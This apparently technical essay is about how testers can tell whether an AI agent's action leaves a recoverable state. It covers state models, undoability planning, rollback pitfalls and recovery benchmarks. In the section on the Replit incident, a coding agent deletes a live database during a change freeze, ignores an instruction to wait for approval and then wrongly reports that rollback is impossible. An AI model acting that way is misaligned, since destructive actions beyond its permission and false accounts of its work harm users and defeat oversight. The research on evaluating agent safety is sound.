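The goal is to have live data while no outsider knows. A state records whether the data is live, whether a backup exists, and whether an outsider knows, so there are $2^3=8$ states. No action takes back a notification, so the goal can't be reached from the four states in which an outsider knows. Two of the other four already meet the goal. In a third, the data is gone but the agent can restore it from the backup. In the last, there is neither data nor a backup, and the agent can only notify someone. The goal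 is therefore reachable from three of the eight states.

The table shows the four states in which no outsider knows.

| Live data | Valid backup | Final-state check | Goal still reachable? | Deleting the data now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | pass | yes | harmless |
| yes | no | pass | yes | a fault |
| no | yes | fail | yes | – |
| no | no | fail | no | – |

If we call a state safe as long as the goal is reachable, the same delete command is harmless when there is a backup and a fault when there isn't. The final-state check can't distinguish the state with a backup from the one without, or a recoverable loss from a permanent one.

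The verdict also depends on the goal combining two concerns. Once an outsider knows, deleting the only copy of the data no longer counts as a fault, because the goal is already unreachable. A tester who cares about both harms should test them separately. If the goal is only to have the data, six of the eight states are recoverable.

Backups can also expire. Suppose this can happen between any two actions. The same three states are still recoverable, because the agent can immediately restore a backup that is still valid. But deleting the data is now a fault even when there is a backup, because the backup may expire before the agent can restore it.

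The model is easy to search because it leaves out what the data contains. A one-kilobyte file alone has $2^{8192}$ (about $10^{2466}$) possible contents. Calling a backup "valid" also assumes that it would restore the data, which is hard to determine.

It is hard to label commands as reversible or irreversible in advance because their effects depend on the state. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tried to label 536 tools that agents can call, using five classes from "no effect" to "irreversible". When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the others were more pessimistic. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The paper's software can rate a tool as more reversible if it confirms before the call that someone has saved the old state.

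### Planning a way back in the cloud

In *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013) built a planning model of 35 operations on Amazon's cloud platform, such as starting a virtual machine or attaching a disk. Administrators can change the platform only through the operations Amazon offers, so they can't restore an earlier state by copying back an old snapshot. Finding a way back is therefore a planning problem. The obvious reverse operation may not be enough. For example, restarting a stopped virtual machine can give it a different network address.

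To check whether an operation can be undone, the program goes through the states in which it might be used. For each possible result, it runs a planner to find a way back to the previous state. Weber and colleagues report that the program checked 1,330 such planning problems in 11 seconds, after they had changed the model in two ways. They dropped properties that users rarely need back, such as creation times, and added a "pseudo-delete", which leaves the resource in place until the user confirms the changes. In the eight-state model, adding a pseudo-delete would amount to making every deletion keep a backup.

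Weber and colleagues describe a positive result as a formal guarantee that users can undo any sequence of the checked operations. But Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, point out that the check can miss a state from which there is no way back, because it assumes that all facts it treats as irrelevant are false. On the Amazon operations it missed no such state, but it wrongly reported that starting a machine was irreversible. The original model lacked the rule that a stopped machine never has a network address attached, so the program included impossible states in its check. Someone had to add the missing conditions by hand.

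Daum and colleagues avoid both problems by having the planner handle all the possible results of an operation together. The plan can check facts along the way and must lead back to whichever state came before the operation. Their program also finds many of the missing conditions automatically. The check took about 15 seconds for the cloud operations.

An agent often doesn't need to undo an action exactly. In the eight-state model, the agent can't undo making a copy, because no action removes a backup, but the extra backup does no harm. Daum and colleagues therefore also test whether the agent can always reach a state at least as good as the one before the action, meaning that everything true then is true again. Deletion fails this test because the agent can reverse it only if a backup exists. They also tried to identify the states in which such an action is reversible, but this was much harder.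 On standard planning puzzles, their planner found partial answers in only five domains.

An irreversible operation is also not always a fault. If the user wants a disk permanently erased, erasing it is the goal.

### What a tester can save, and what gets lost

A tester who has no model can use the software itself as a simulator. A snapshot saves a virtual machine's disk and, if needed, its memory. Replaying the agent's recorded actions from a clean start may reproduce a later state. A database transaction lets the tester cancel changes before they become final, and the database's log may help reverse them afterwards. Version control, such as Git, keeps old versions of files. But each of these methods covers only part of what an agent can change.

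Waghmare and Sufi tested several ways of undoing an agent's action on small examples.

| Way back | What it restored | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a saved copy of a file | the original text | it erased a colleague's later edit |
| Undo a Git commit made during a merge | the files and the branch | Git lost its record of the unfinished merge |
| Remove a newly created database table | the original tables and rows | it erased a row that someone had since added to the new table |
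| Reopen a closed tab in Chromium or Firefox | text in a plain text box | text in a rich-text editor was gone |

In the third case, the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a comparison with the original state would have counted the recovery as perfect. A transaction wouldn't have helped with the database updates tested, because the tool committed each update before returning. Reopening a closed tab in Safari didn't restore even the unsaved text in the plain box.

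Running programs are another part of the state. *DeltaBox* (2026) observes that some coding agents reset their files with Git, which leaves the programs in memory unchanged. A server might then keep running code that is no longer on the disk.

Effects outside the machine are harder to reverse. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that starts a rented server. Restoring the agent's local files doesn't shut down the server, so the system also has to send the provider a shutdown request. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that prepares a compensating action like this for each supported outside call and rejects calls for which it can't. Restoring an old state can also do new harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that after a restore, an agent may repeat an outside action, such as paying a bill, unless the system has recorded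 that the action already happened.

Even a technically successful rollback can leave things inconsistent. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that proposes meeting times and then sends invitations. If the calendar data turns out to be old, the system can roll back and repeat the first step, but the invitations already sent may refer to a time that is no longer possible. DART therefore blocks the rollback of a step if later, finished work has used its results.

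Sent messages can make an oracle's job easier or harder, depending on the objective. If the objective is to keep a secret from outsiders, it becomes impossible once one of them reads a message that reveals the secret. If the objective is to keep a customer, the oracle would have to predict how the customer will react to a correction.

Finally, a desktop offers too many actions to try them all. A 1920 by 1080 pixel screen has 2,073,600 places to click. If the tester waits ten seconds after each click for the screen to settle, trying every click from one state takes 240 days, and trying every pair of clicks takes 2.7 million years. Most clicks in the same area do the same thing, so a search that takes advantage of this would need far fewer. But it would also have to consider typing, and the number of possible texts is practically unlimited.

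### Restoring a snapshot and recovering

The tester's ability to restore a snapshot doesn't show that the agent could have recovered. If restoring counted as one of the agent's actions, no state inside the machine would be a dead end. The tester should use the snapshot only to protect the search, as in Shaik and Venkataraman's reset oracle for robots. Each attempt should use only actions the agent could have taken.

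Some systems let the agent return to an earlier state. AgentRewind saves the conversation and the workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it can pick an earlier checkpoint, write a note about what it has learned and continue from there. Zhuang and colleagues compared this with carrying on, restarting from scratch, and having a second model review each action for safety. AgentRewind completed the most tasks with both GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

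A tool like AgentRewind changes which states are recoverable. If the agent in the eight-state model can rewind to a checkpoint from when the data existed, the state with neither data nor a backup also becomes recoverable, bringing the total to four. The other four states remain dead ends because AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. Deleting the only copy can therefore be a fault for an agent without the tool but harmless for an agent with it.

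### Can computer-use agents find their own way back?

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested whether agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard can return to an earlier state by themselves. The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the agent complete a task, then replay its actions three times. Keep the run only if every replay also completes the task.
2. Replay the run up to some step. The state reached there is the target.
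3. Have a copy of the agent deliberately go off course.
4. Let the original agent act, either with instructions to return to the target or without any.
5. Replay the rest of the successful run from wherever the agent ends up.

The recovery oracle reports success if the screen after the agent's recovery looks almost identical to the target and the final replay completes the task. Bang and colleagues include the replay because screenshots can miss changes the agent made, such as an edit to a hidden configuration file.

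When the screenshot test and the replay disagreed, the screenshot test matched the human verdict 61.2% of the time, the replay 38.8%, and the combination 81.2%. The combination requires both tests to pass, so its verdict in all these cases was "not recovered", which means that people judged about four fifths of these attempts to be failures. The human verdicts are imperfect too, because the judges worked from screenshots and records of actions and could miss the same hidden changes. In 50 cases where the oracle and GPT-5.4 disagreed, people agreed with the oracle 54% of the time, which is too close to half to show that the oracle is the better judge.

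Without instructions to recover, agents rarely returned to the target. The table shows how often they did on OSWorld for each step limit.

| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 5 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

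The first three probably did worse with more steps because an agent that corrects its mistake and continues the task is no longer in the target state, which the oracle counts as a failure. Telling the agents to return to the target raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. Bang and colleagues conclude that the agents have some ability to recover but don't use it unprompted. UI-TARS and EvoCUA, which had extra training for operating computers, gained less from the instructions than the others.

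These rates don't measure how often an agent was at fault, because the procedure doesn't check whether the agent could still get back to the target with a mouse and keyboard. If the copy closed an unsaved document, for example, the agent might have no way to bring the text back. An agent can also complete the task by another route without ever returning to the target.

The replay in the last step is more useful for finding faults. If it completes the task, the state it started from was recoverable, but a failed replay doesn't show that the state was unrecoverable. The test is therefore sound but incomplete, provided that replays are reliable. They often aren't, judging by the filter in the first step, which removed more than a third of the candidate runs.

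Bang and colleagues also looked at whether recovery helps agents complete their tasks. They took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, reconstructed earlier states by replay and let the agent try again from there. This worked better than starting over, especially when the agent had only a few attempts. The results were mixed when the agents had to do the recovering themselves:

| Agent | Tasks completed without recovery | With recovery |
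|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

Each setting had only two runs, and the differences are about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the rates may be weak evidence about current agents.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data.

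Accounts differ on how Lemkin recovered the data. Fortune reported that he did it manually, but in a post that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the rollback had worked after all. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. However, that documentation described the development environment, so it may not have applied to a live database.

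In terms of the eight-state model, the data was gone but recoverable, and the agent reported that it was gone for good. A final-state check would have failed the agent whether or not the data was recoverable. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could still restore, so an agent's own opinion about whether a loss is permanent can't replace an oracle.

The deletion was a fault if the objective is that nobody ever deletes the live database, but not if the objective is only that the data can be restored, because the data was still recoverable. The agent had also ignored an instruction not to proceed without approval. If it already believed that rollback was impossible when it deleted the database, the deletion was reckless even though the data survived. We can't tell whether it believed this, because it claimed that rollback was impossible only after the deletion.

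Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback system. Separating the databases makes it harder for the agent to delete live data, and better rollback makes it more likely that users can recover from a deletion.

### Which environments allow an exact oracle?

An exact oracle has to prove both that some states are recoverable and that others are dead ends. In software, proving that a state is recoverable is usually much easier than proving that it is a dead end.

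| Environment | Can it prove a state recoverable? | Can it prove a dead end? | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small, accurate model | yes | yes | exact |
| A real cloud service with a written model | yes, if the plan also works on the service | only if the model is right | exact for the model, one-sided for the service |
| Simulated apps with snapshots | yes, by finding a successful run | only if the task allows few actions | usually one-sided |
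| A desktop or code project in an isolated virtual machine | yes, if replays are reliable | rarely | one-sided |
| Live services with other users | only by actually recovering | only in special cases, such as a message someone has read | none in general |

The ratings depend on the task as well as the environment. An exact oracle may be possible in a virtual machine if the agent can use only five commands on two files, but it may not be possible in a simulated office with a few apps if the agent can write any text.

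Some dead ends have a short proof that needs no search. Suppose a tester runs the same delete command from two snapshots that differ only in the contents of one file. If the resulting states are identical, nothing in them shows which contents the file had, so no policy can be guaranteed to restore the right ones. The states have to match completely, including leftover data on the disk, any copies elsewhere, and the agent's memory, because a language model that read a short file before deleting it may be able to reproduce it.

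### Is it worth building replicas of software?

A replica is a simplified copy of an application, built so that a program can save, restore and change its entire state. This lets testers do things that would be impossible or harmful in the real application. For example, Wang and colleagues ran an agent's planned action in ToolSandbox, then changed one fact about the world and ran the action again. If the result was different, the action depended on that fact. They could also replay each test exactly. Because emails sent in a replica reach nobody, a search can try sending one repeatedly.

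The main argument against replicas is that the details they leave out can determine whether a recovery works. A simple replica of Git might well omit the record of an unfinished merge, and a replica of "a browser" would have to choose between Firefox and Safari. The model of Amazon's operations covered only 35 of them and still needed corrections. Someone also has to update the replica whenever the real application changes.

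Building replicas of whole desktops doesn't seem worthwhile for finding faults. They would still be too large to search completely, so they would mostly provide a one-sided oracle, which a snapshot of the real software already provides with fewer inaccuracies. Replicas make more sense for studying applications that a tester can't copy, such as a bank's payment system.

A more promising approach is to build small models of just the operations that can cause a loss, such as deleting, overwriting, paying, sending and changing access rights. These operations often depend on only a few facts, so a planner may be able to search every case. The tester can then replay the planner's recovery plans in a snapshot of the real software. For a database, this could mean restoring the backup to a spare machine before letting an agent delete anything.
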